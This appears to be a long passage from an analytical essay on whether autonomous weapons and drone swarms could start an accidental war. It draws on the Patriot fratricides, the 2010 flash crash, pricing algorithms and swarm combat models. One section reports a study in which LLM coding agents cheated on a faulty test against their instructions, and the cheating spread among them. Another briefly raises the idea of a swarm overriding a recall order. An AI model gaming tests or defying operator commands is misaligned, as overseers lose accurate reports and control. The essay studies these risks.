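This is a strong reason to expect such weapons to fail, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will deploy them. An army can field software that it has never tested against a real enemy, and Parnas's argument implies that all its software is untested in this way. If Lindsay and Parnas are right, the first premise, that armed forces will let machines decide when to fire, is a little less likely, and the second, that weapons will act on false signs of attack, is more likely.

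Lindsay also expects armed forces to use AI more in orderly settings than in chaotic ones. A peacetime border is quite orderly. The same patrols pass every week, and a surveillance network can collect years of data on them. But the data contain no examples of the most important event, a real surprise attack. Software trained on such data might recognise normal traffic very well but have little basis for judging anything unusual.

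An older objection comes from *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the research organisation CNA. Lewis (2018) found that common fears about autonomous weapons left out how armed forces use weapons, "as part of a larger process for delivering the use of force". In that process, people develop and test a weapon, write the law and policy that govern it, and plan the operations in which it fires. Lewis judged the risks behind these fears to be low.

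He measured risk in outcomes such as civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, so his verdict doesn't settle whether two states' weapons could start a war. The larger process is still a good reason to doubt the first premise. Before a weapon can fire on its own at a rival's ships in peacetime, many people have to allow it, and any of them may object. But once it has permission, most of that process is over and cannot affect an exchange that lasts 20 seconds.

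### Approval in name only

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. Horowitz cites 1990s studies of it in aircraft cockpits and connects it to a cycle in how people regard a new technology. At first they trust the technology more than it deserves. Later the technology may improve faster than their trust in it, until experience teaches them how much to trust it.

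The cycle exposes a weakness in his argument about caution. Armed forces want systems that work, but they choose the ones they believe work, and in the first phase they overestimate how well the systems work. Scharre gave Rodriguez a civilian example, the fatal accidents in which Tesla drivers trusted the car's autopilot too much.

The bias can also make human approval a formality. If an officer's software marks 1,000 aircraft as hostile during a campaign and is right about 990, an officer who approves every one will be right 99 percent of the time. Careful checking takes seconds, and the delay may get the crew killed. After a few weeks the officer may press the button out of habit. If so, a person is still formally in the loop, but the machine has in effect decided to fire on the ten aircraft it misidentified.

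Peacetime experience could instead teach crews to doubt the machines. If no attack ever comes, every alarm is false, and a crew that sees one each week will learn to doubt them. A system so reliable that its first false alarm comes only after years is more dangerous, because its crew has had no practice in doubting it and its record seems to justify trust.

Even an officer who approves attacks out of habit takes a second or two to do so, and might refuse one. Requiring that approval is therefore safer than letting the weapon fire without it, though perhaps not by much.

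Commanders can also weaken formal rules in practice. According to Mako, commanders in a hard-fought war may come to see taking people out of the loop as a practical necessity and do so before policymakers agree. A software update can let a drone fire without waiting for approval, and it can reach many units within days. Rules that governments wrote for ships and aircraft assume that a weapon changes little after its review.

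### Permission to fire in peacetime

Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when their drones reportedly chose their own targets, and the Patriot incidents happened during the invasion of Iraq. These cases support the premise that armed forces will let machines decide when to fire, but only in wars already in progress, where jamming is constant and a mistaken attack adds little to the destruction. For an accidental war to start, a country would have to let its weapons fire at a rival's forces while the two were still at peace, and none of these incidents shows that.

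Automatic ship defences come closest to letting machines decide when to fire, because a crew can switch them on during a crisis. But they are meant for incoming missiles, and people have to activate them. The United States and Iran were not formally at war when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but the ship's crew decided to fire. The American AI strategy includes an instruction for officials to weigh risks in peacetime as if they were at war, but it covers matters such as data sharing, testing and contracts, not when a weapon may fire.

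The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no such permission exists. Governments usually keep their rules of engagement secret, and one that had given its weapons this freedom would have particular reason to hide the details, because a rival could use them to provoke or evade the weapons. It might still announce the permission itself to deter attack. A state may have let its weapons decide when to fire on ships, vehicles or launchers in peacetime, but nobody has shown publicly that this has happened.

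The earlier arithmetic suggests why such delegation may be rare. The commander stood to lose 40 vehicles by keeping human approval, but only if the enemy attacked. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent, the expected loss is at most 0.4 of a vehicle, far below the 10 lost to mistakes under delegation. Even if the enemy is certain to have delegated, doing the same reduces expected losses only when the chance of an attack seems higher than one in four. Mistakes may be rarer on a quiet border than in battle, which would lower the figure of 10, but a single mistake could start a war, which would raise it.

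During a crisis, commanders' estimate of the chance of attack can rise within a day past the level at which they would let weapons fire without human approval. An accidental war could therefore start even if both sides had required that approval throughout years of peace. Two opposing commanders could each drop the requirement on the worst night of a dispute because an attack seemed likely. The weapons would then be free to fire when both sides were most inclined to believe a false alarm.

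Scharre told Rodriguez that the broad shift to combat too fast for people will probably take decades. He pointed out that people still steered most drones in Ukraine, that the drones hardly cooperated, and that AI made up about 1 percent of the US defence budget. He spoke in October 2025, before the $54 billion request and the Zaporizhzhia attack, so at least the budget share may soon be out of date.

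His forecast also concerns a whole front where thousands of machines on each side react to one another. Two patrols of uncrewed boats in a disputed strait could start shooting at each other long before any army had reorganised on that scale, if their commanders had authorised them to fire.

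## How automated systems set each other off

The second premise is that some weapons will act on a false sign of attack and that nobody can predict how the other side's weapons will respond. There is no public record of rival states' autonomous weapons firing at each other, so the evidence has to come from other automated systems. Missile batteries have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, which shows how a false sign can arise. Trading and pricing programs show how one program can respond to another when their owners compete and keep their code secret.

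### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Interaction is complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Coupling is tight when parts affect each other so quickly that an error spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow, a sociologist, called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, however careful its operators are, though he did not think they were common.

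One of his examples, which Scharre retells, was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

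Perrow's theory also explains why such systems are hard to manage. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), tight coupling calls for central authority because small mishaps grow fast, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

High-reliability theory holds that well-run organisations can move authority up or down the ranks as the situation requires. Its supporters studied crews with excellent safety records, including those of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. Such organisations study their failures and defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for handling autonomous weapons.

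The two theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow claimed only that an accident will come eventually, so 20 years without one would not refute him. After any accident, a defender of high-reliability theory can reply that the organisation was not reliable enough. Perrow's theory has an advantage for weapons that face a rival, because crews cannot practise with the enemy's machines the way a carrier's crew practises launching aircraft every day. Ding adds that many of the military operations in these studies protected safety from competing goals, which is rarely possible in combat.

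### Faults that date from the design

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both theories focus on too late a stage in a system's life. They look at how armed forces run a system once they have it, but officials and contractors settle most of what makes software safe or unsafe years earlier. According to one study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions occur in the concept stage. Under the usual "waterfall" method, developers finish each stage before starting the next. The people who will operate the system try it only near the end, when changing the design costs too much.

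In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a US barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had been running so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. Ding argues that neither older theory explains the failure well, since the fault was well understood and better discipline in the battery would not have removed it.

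He finds a similar history behind the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing, although the ship's computer had the correct altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with older versions of the system, had pushed in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing. RCA left it out, so the crew had to compare successive readings themselves.

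A different explanation of the crew's mistake is that two ships' systems interacted. A second American warship, the USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner. On this account, the computer on the Vincennes replaced its own track number for the airliner with the one from the Sides, and soon gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. If so, two friendly systems exchanged correct data and still gave an officer a false sign of attack.

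Ding's remedy is to involve operators in design from the start. His only success story is the scheduling program for the evacuation flights from Kabul in August 2021. When the program began to fail under the number of flights, the US Air Force's own developers fixed it within 12 hours with advice from its users. But this was a single mission, the software controlled no weapons, and all four of his main cases are American. His theory convincingly explains why a weapon might misidentify what it detects. It explains less about how two sides' weapons interact, because neither side can involve the enemy's operators in designing its own weapons.

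### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's equipment without triggering a warning in the cockpit.

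The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their self-defence rules and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. This battery also had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

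Two days later, according to Ding, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Of all the incidents in that war, this one most resembles the exchange that the flash-war argument describes, because automated equipment produced what looked like an attack and the apparent target fired back. But the pilot decided to fire, and the exchange ended after one missile. The two units were on the same side, so they had every reason to stop.

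After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept the batteries' software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody readied them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley believes that it searched for the missile, found none and homed in on the nearby aircraft instead.

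The false missile probably resulted from several radars interacting. Ding explains that when Patriot radars were close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" of missiles. This could happen even if every radar worked properly, so testing one radar alone would not have revealed the problem.

Ding accepts that the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory fairly well. His own theory fits the loss of the Tornado better, because trouble identifying friendly aircraft had shown up in training exercises for years. High-reliability theory also has some support. Hawley reports that the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews after 1991, and that he had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. Armed forces could have prevented the Tornado accident by fixing faults they already knew about. The F/A-18 accident is more worrying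 for rival forces, whose sensors would operate close together for the first time in a real crisis.

These accidents were rare relative to the number of flights but common relative to the number of times the Patriots fired. Scharre notes that the US and its allies flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, so a Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in roughly one sortie in 20,000. But the batteries fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those hit friendly aircraft.

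### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The Patriot cases provide little evidence of how a rival's machines would respond to a false alarm. The flash war is named after a crash that involved programs with competing owners. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the sequence of events from the official inquiry by the staffs of two US regulators.

At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought contracts and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and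 their price had dropped 5.1 percent. Buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

The exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price steadied and began to climb, but many individual shares kept falling for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

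The selling program was linked to all the others because its rule tied its selling speed to trading volume. It counted every trade as volume, including those in which fast programs passed contracts back and forth. If those programs traded eight times as much, it would try to sell eight times as fast, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived. The rule was reasonable on a quiet day, when heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers.

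Accounts still differ on how far the algorithms caused the crash. The official report attributed it to the large sale and the automated trading that followed. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders as buyers disappeared. The official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so their finding does not independently support it. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulatory official said that the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash.

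Slides for *The Flash Crash*, by the same researchers, add that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. If so, their programs did not malfunction. The same behaviour had done no visible harm on the earlier days, but it made the fall steeper once a large seller appeared. A firm that tested its program on any of those days would have found nothing to correct.

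### The $23.7 million textbook

A much simpler case involved only two programs. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, and let software set the price. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the first seller's program charged 99.83 percent of the second seller's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the second seller's program charged about 127 percent of the first seller's price. A reader of the article suggested that a seller might charge such a markup because it can list a book it does not own and buy a rival's copy if an order comes in.

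Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a book starting at $135 passes $23 million after about 51 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when the first seller noticed and cut its price to $106.23. The other seller's program promptly set its price at $134.97, and five days later the price had risen to $237.19.

Neither program had a bug. If the second seller had added less than 0.17 percent, the same programs would have slowly lowered the price. Whether the price exploded therefore depended on the two rules multiplied together, much as the reply rate in the earlier illustration depended on both sides' weapons, and each seller knew only its own rule. A runaway exchange can also be slow. Anyone watching the listing could have stopped this one early, but nobody was. Armed forces would surely watch their weapons more closely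 than a bookseller watches one listing among thousands, so the comparison is useful mainly for the arithmetic.

### Experiments with AI agents

Both pricing programs followed fixed formulas. Newer software agents, which use large language models to plan and carry out tasks, respond to each other in less predictable ways. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how one agent's misbehaviour affects others, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test and allowed them to report the problem instead.

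In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 percent) cheated too.

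In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the same networks moved to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but behaviour varied widely between models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

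These results are good evidence that testing one agent alone can miss how it behaves among others, but they are weak evidence about weapons. The agents were teammates doing desk work, and the shortcut that spread among them was one they could read in a shared file and copy. Opposing weapons share no such file, and the danger is that they will react to each other rather than imitate each other. The agents also lost nothing by cheating, while a weapon that fires may use up its ammunition or draw fire on itself. Finally, the experiment was designed to make honest work fail, a pressure with no obvious counterpart in a patrol boat's software.

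### Rivals who hide their software

Markets are also an imperfect guide to weapons, because opposing forces are usually less tightly coupled than trading programs. An exchange handles thousands of linked trades a second, and each can move a price that other programs react to immediately. Two patrols in a strait might come within range of each other a few times a day, and most of those meetings would affect no other vessel. The coupling becomes tighter in a crisis, when both sides crowd the same waters and connect more of their weapons to the same warnings.

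Recovery is also easier in a market than after a clash at sea, where sunken ships are lost for good. On 6 May, buyers returned because shares were cheap, and prices regained most of their losses within an hour. Investigators also had records showing which account made each trade and the order of trades within each second, yet experts still disagreed about the cause. After a clash at sea, each government would have only its own records and good reason to doubt the other's.

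Another difference, Scharre points out, is that everyone who works at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas armed forces face an enemy who wants their systems to fail. A rival that doesn't want a fight might still start one by feeding a weapon false data in peacetime to find out how it behaves.

Each side can test its weapons against a simulated opponent. If a weapon gets through 3,000 simulated encounters without firing wrongly, its makers can be 95 percent confident that it fires wrongly less than about once in 1,000 encounters. But that figure applies only to the simulated opponent. The makers had to guess how the real opponent behaves, and a wrong guess makes both the weapon's design and the test results unreliable. Watching the rival's patrols would not show whether the guess is right, because the rival may load different software in a crisis. The only realistic test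 would be to provoke the other side's weapons and see whether they fire, which could cause the clash that the test is meant to prevent. Two governments could instead test their software together, or let a neutral laboratory do it, but both would have to give up the secrecy that protects their weapons.

The lack of a realistic test might make designers careful. An engineer who cannot predict the other side's response has reason to build a weapon that moves away from a suspected attack, waits for a second sensor to confirm it, or fires once and then stops. Commanders who know that nobody has tested the two sides' systems together may keep requiring human approval for the same reason. If both sides reasoned this way, most chance encounters would end without escalating.

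But not knowing the enemy can also lead designers to make weapons quicker to fire. The Patriot's makers could not be sure which anti-radiation missiles a battery would face, so they programmed it to recognise the many types available around the world. This reduced the risk of missing a real missile but made false alarms more likely, because the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The British inquiry thought that much narrower criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

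The Patriot units became more cautious after the F/A-18 was lost. The US Air Force, which controlled their operations, took away their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and a similar restriction still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. He points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile must be intercepted, so the order in effect removed the Patriots from the war. The order did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them. Commanders would find it much harder to give such an order if they expected a rival to attack within hours.

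## What swarms add

When a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile in 2003, only that battery fired. In a swarm, one drone's mistaken detection could send dozens of weapons at the same object, because the drones share what they detect and divide the attack among themselves. Swarms could therefore make weapons more likely to act on a false sign of attack, and make it harder to predict how the other side's weapons will respond. They may also increase the advantage of shooting first.

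### Local rules and group behaviour

Engineers took the idea of a robot swarm from animals. An ant colony can find the shortest of several routes to food although no single ant compares them. Ants leave scent as they walk and follow the scent of others, and the scent builds up fastest on the route that takes the least time. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes robot swarms that work on similar principles. The swarm has no central controller. Each robot senses and communicates only over a short distance and has no view of the whole, but it contributes to a common task.

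The rules can be very short. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that moved away from any neighbour closer than 2 units, moved towards any neighbour between 2 and 3 units away, and ignored the rest. Many swarm programs also make each robot match its neighbours' speed and direction. A few dozen drones with such rules can fly as a loose group and close the gap after losing a member, though no program describes the group's shape.

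Engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from many interactions like these rather than from instructions in any single program. Emergence makes a swarm adaptable but also hard to predict, because a small change in a local rule can have a large effect on the group. Hälterlein quotes a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that it would be difficult to know in advance whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

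In *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, Klare goes further and wonders whether a swarm that lost contact with its operators might override an instruction to return to base. He gives no example of this, but there is reason for concern without it, because emergent behaviour can surprise a commander even if every drone follows its program exactly.

### From one detection to a group attack

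Suppose the northern state on the strait has 12 armed drones searching a stretch of water, with permission to attack any vessel that launches a missile. The spacing rule keeps them apart, so their cameras cover different areas. One camera records a flash on a southern patrol boat, and the drone's software estimates an 80 percent chance that it was a missile launch. The drone broadcasts the boat's position and this estimate by radio, and its neighbours pass the message on.

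The two nearest drones then turn their cameras towards the boat and send their own estimates. Under a simple voting rule, the swarm treats the boat as a target if at least two of the three estimates exceed 70 percent.

Next the drones divide the work, often by a kind of auction. Each drone calculates a bid for attacking the boat, such as its flying time plus a penalty for a low battery, and the lowest bids win. If the plan calls for three attackers and the four lowest bids are 25, 40, 55 and 90 seconds, the first three drones attack and the fourth keeps searching. The attackers approach from different sides. If the boat's crew shoots one down, the remaining drones bid again to replace it.

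Clark and colleagues used a related method for many targets at once. Their program assigned the enemy drone that had advanced furthest to the nearest defender, then the next furthest to the nearest defender still free, and so on. It repeated the assignments at every step, so a defender could change targets in mid-flight. The method assumes that the drones communicate perfectly or that each one knows the whole situation, and either will rarely be true of a real swarm.

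This cycle may or may not include an operator. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes a Ukrainian practice in which software works out which drone is best placed for a task from its location, payload and chance of survival. The operator then confirms the target and decides whether to attack. The rest of the cycle could run unchanged without this approval, and the swarm would then be an autonomous weapon.

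### Swarms and salvos

*Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi, uses the word "swarm" more strictly than news reports, which often apply it to any large group of drones. A hundred drones that take off together and fly along programmed routes are a salvo. They come much closer to being a swarm if they exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Drones that follow a synchronised plan without communicating may still look like a swarm from the ground.

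One way to tell a swarm from a salvo would be to shoot down a third of the drones and watch the rest. Some survivors in a swarm would take over the lost drones' targets, while those in a salvo would all continue to their own.

The distinction matters for accidental war because the drones in a salvo do not pass on false alarms or react to an enemy's movements. The salvo may still be launched by mistake, and the other side may misread it.

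### How one false detection spreads

Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy does not make up for unreliable information and "can accelerate the consequences", even though they develop swarm software and have a commercial reason to praise it.

How far an error spreads depends on how the swarm accepts reports. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm during a patrol. If 100 drones patrol together and any single report is enough to start an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If a second drone must look at the same object and agree, and its errors are independent of the first drone's, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

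Drones in a swarm usually have the same cameras and software, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the second drone repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the chance of a mistaken attack is almost 5 percent. But sunlight reflects off a wing in a narrow beam, so a drone a kilometre away might see no flash. A swarm that required a second view from a different direction could be safer than a lone missile battery.

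Relayed messages can also create false confidence. If one drone reports a flash as a launch and two others pass the report on, a fourth drone may receive three messages about the same flash. Its software may count them as three separate sightings unless each message identifies the drone that made the original report. Labelling messages this way would prevent this particular error, but designers would have to anticipate it.

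An operator cannot catch such errors by checking every drone. At five seconds per camera picture, one look at each of 100 drones takes more than eight minutes. The operator has to rely on a summary, and a summary that lists three confirmations doesn't show that all three came from one flash. Hälterlein recalls that John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who promoted swarming as a tactic for soldiers, thought somebody in a military swarm must keep "topsight", an overall view. A person with an overall view of hundreds of drones will know little about any one of them.

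### Simulated battles between swarms

In one of Clark and colleagues' simulations, 40 attacking drones flew towards a base and 40 defenders came out to meet them. The two swarms had identical weapons and the same rules for staying together, but only the attackers had a rule to steer away from nearby opponents. The attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, which turned to chase them. The attackers eventually destroyed every defender and the base. The swarms also had different destinations, so the avoidance rule may not explain the whole result. The researchers judged that the attackers' advantage was hard to foresee without running the simulation.

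Testing every combination of two swarms' behaviour soon becomes impossible. If each of ten drones can be searching, approaching, evading or attacking, the swarm has 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. A computer that checks a thousand per second would finish in about 17 minutes. Two such swarms have 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and the same computer would need about 35 years. Positions, speeds and delayed messages would add many more combinations.

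But engineers don't have to check every combination. Clark and colleagues varied the number of drones, their weapon ranges and their rates of fire, and found that the results fell close to a single curve. The formula they fitted to it implies, for example, that stopping 50 attackers takes about 83 defenders with equal weapons. Nobody could have worked out that number from the drones' rules, but it was predictable on average after enough simulations.

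This weakens Altmann and Sauer's claim that nobody can work out every outcome in advance, but only for someone who knows both sides' rules. The researchers stress that their formula applies only to their own model, which they have not checked against real drones. The formula also predicts an average, whereas in a crisis the two swarms would meet once.

A defender might learn some of the enemy's rules by watching. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) describes earlier work in which a neural network identified an attacking swarm's tactics from a short record of its movements. The network chose from only four tactics, so it could not have identified a new one that a rival loaded on the day of the fight.

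Opponents that adapt are harder to prepare for. *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* (2022) reports that a defensive program for large swarms coped with the most common forms of attack but still needed testing against an enemy that acts intelligently. *UC-PSRO* (2026) trained a simulated swarm against a changing set of opponents and with more varied goals, which together made the swarm much slower to learn how to complete its mission.

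A swarm can respond to an attack without violence. In *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated defenders surrounded an attacking swarm and herded it towards a safe area. This worked against a V-shaped formation, two groups approaching from different directions, and two groups arriving one after the other. Two swarms with such rules might crowd each other without firing, but a rival could easily mistake encirclement for preparation to attack.

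All of these simulations begin with an attack or a combat mission already under way. Nobody appears to have published one in which each swarm must first judge whether the other is attacking. The existing simulations are therefore useful evidence about who would win a fight between swarms, but provide little evidence about how likely such a fight is to begin by mistake.

### The value of the first shot

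A standard model of combat shows why the first shot could matter so much. The engineer Frederick Lanchester introduced it during the First World War, and Randow, Allaire and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws*, use it as the starting point for a model of drone attacks. Let A and B be the numbers of working drones in two swarms with equal weapons, and let each drone destroy k enemies per second. Then

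dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

The more drones one side has, the faster the other side loses its own. If the two sides have A and B drones, and each drone destroys enemy drones at a rate k, then A² and B² both fall at the rate 2kAB. The difference A² − B² therefore stays the same throughout the fight, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Suppose two swarms of 100 drones meet, and one destroys 30 of the other's drones before the other fires back. The fight continues at 100 against 70. When the smaller swarm is gone, the larger one still has √(100² − 70²) = √5,100, or about 71 drones. It has lost about 29 drones and destroyed 100. If each drone destroys one enemy drone every ten seconds, the fight after the first strike lasts less than nine seconds.

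Even a small head start makes a large difference in this model.

| Drones destroyed before the reply | Survivors in the swarm that fired first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 30 | 71 |
| 50 | 87 |

In a real fight, luck would easily outweigh a lead of one drone. A lead of 30 is harder to overcome.

These numbers also show how a crisis could tempt a commander to fire first. A first strike that destroys 30 enemy drones leaves the commander with 71, while waiting leaves 100 if the enemy doesn't attack and none if it does. Counting only drones, firing first looks better once the chance of an attack exceeds about 29 percent. A government would also consider the harm of starting a war, which is far greater than the loss of 100 drones, but a program written to preserve the swarm might not.

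The square law depends on strong assumptions. Randow and colleagues point out that every drone must be able to attack the enemy force at all times, wherever it is, and that its weapons must stay equally effective. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay add that no drone may waste shots on targets already destroyed, that both sides must commit their whole force at the start, and that the loser must fight until nothing is left. If drones fire into an area without aiming at individual targets, a different law applies, and a swarm of 100 fighting a swarm of 70 ends with only 30 survivors.

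Many small drones also explode when they hit their target, so each can attack only once. Randow and colleagues account for this with a number that relates the defending drones' losses to those they inflict. If it takes one drone to destroy one drone, the swarm that strikes first loses 30 to destroy 30, and the fight continues at 70 against 70, so striking first gains nothing. The advantage returns when one drone can destroy many, for example by hitting a ship that carries 50 drones before it can launch them.

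Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones resemble missiles more than guns. Lanchester assumed continuous fire, but missiles and drones arrive in salvos. The naval officer Wayne Hughes developed a separate model for salvos. In that model, a weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one with a single unanswered salvo, and Hughes's advice was to "fire effectively first".

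Suppose each side has ten uncrewed boats, and each boat carries two missiles that hit half the time. The side that fires all 20 missiles first can expect ten hits, enough to sink every enemy boat if each hit lands on a different one. If the boats are scattered and each side can find only five of the other's, the side that fires first sinks five, and the remaining five fire ten missiles and sink five in return. Each side ends with five boats, the same result as if they had fired together. Hughes likewise concluded that fleets should disperse. Two dispersed swarms would have less reason to fear waiting than two clustered within range of each other.

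### Two swarms at close range

In the crisis that Altmann and Sauer imagine between two neighbouring swarms, a swarm that detects a possible attack can evade, which seems safer than firing, but a sudden evasive move can itself look like an attack. If fifty drones in one swarm turn sharply to avoid a missile that doesn't exist, the other swarm's software may classify the turn as the start of an attack run.

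The southern swarm then faces what Altmann and Sauer call a "use-them-or-lose-them situation". If it waits for a clearer sign, it may lose many drones before it can reply, and Lanchester's arithmetic suggests it would then lose the rest. They think people could still take part in decisions that can safely wait a few seconds for a message and a few minutes for thought. Two swarms a few hundred metres apart would not have that much time. Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, expects similar pressure to grow between nuclear-armed states.

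Altmann and Sauer concede that the mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides. A swarm could still attack a crewed ship by mistake, but officers would then decide how to respond, at human speed.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a far more extreme scenario, in which rival states guard their borders with millions of drones and program their "red lines" into the software. One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange grows into a global war. The scenario assumes that governments have given machines almost all control and that each response provokes a larger one. It shows how the two sides' fixed rules could together escalate a conflict, but the paper offers no evidence that any state would adopt such rules.

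### Swarms in service by late 2026

The best-known early test took place in October 2016, when American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones. The Pentagon reported that the drones made decisions collectively and flew in adaptive formations. Its officials gave commands to the swarm as a whole. According to Hälterlein, a few drones appeared to crash and the others rearranged themselves to cover the gap. The test showed that a swarm of that size could fly together, but it involved no enemy.

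Ukraine has gone furthest in using swarms in combat. Fink and Westlake report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, but they don't specify how many involved several drones working together. According to Militarnyi, an operator using Swarmer's Styx system sets the mission and the target area, and the drones then divide scouting and attack roles among themselves and adjust to losses. Militarnyi describes groups of three, eight or as many as 25 drones, which it considers far short of hundreds operating across a large area. *Stronger together* describes a group of one scout and two bombers, in which the operator found a target with the scout and the bombers attacked it automatically.

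Russia launches far more drones but coordinates them less. Its factories build thousands of long-range Shahed-type drones a month, and it sends hundreds at a time with decoys to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Militarnyi found no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets after losses or reorganise an attack in flight. Some decoys may serve as radio relays, which would be a step towards a swarm. Large numbers of drones can be very effective without acting as a swarm, as Ukraine showed on 1 June 2025 when it attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that followed a human plan.

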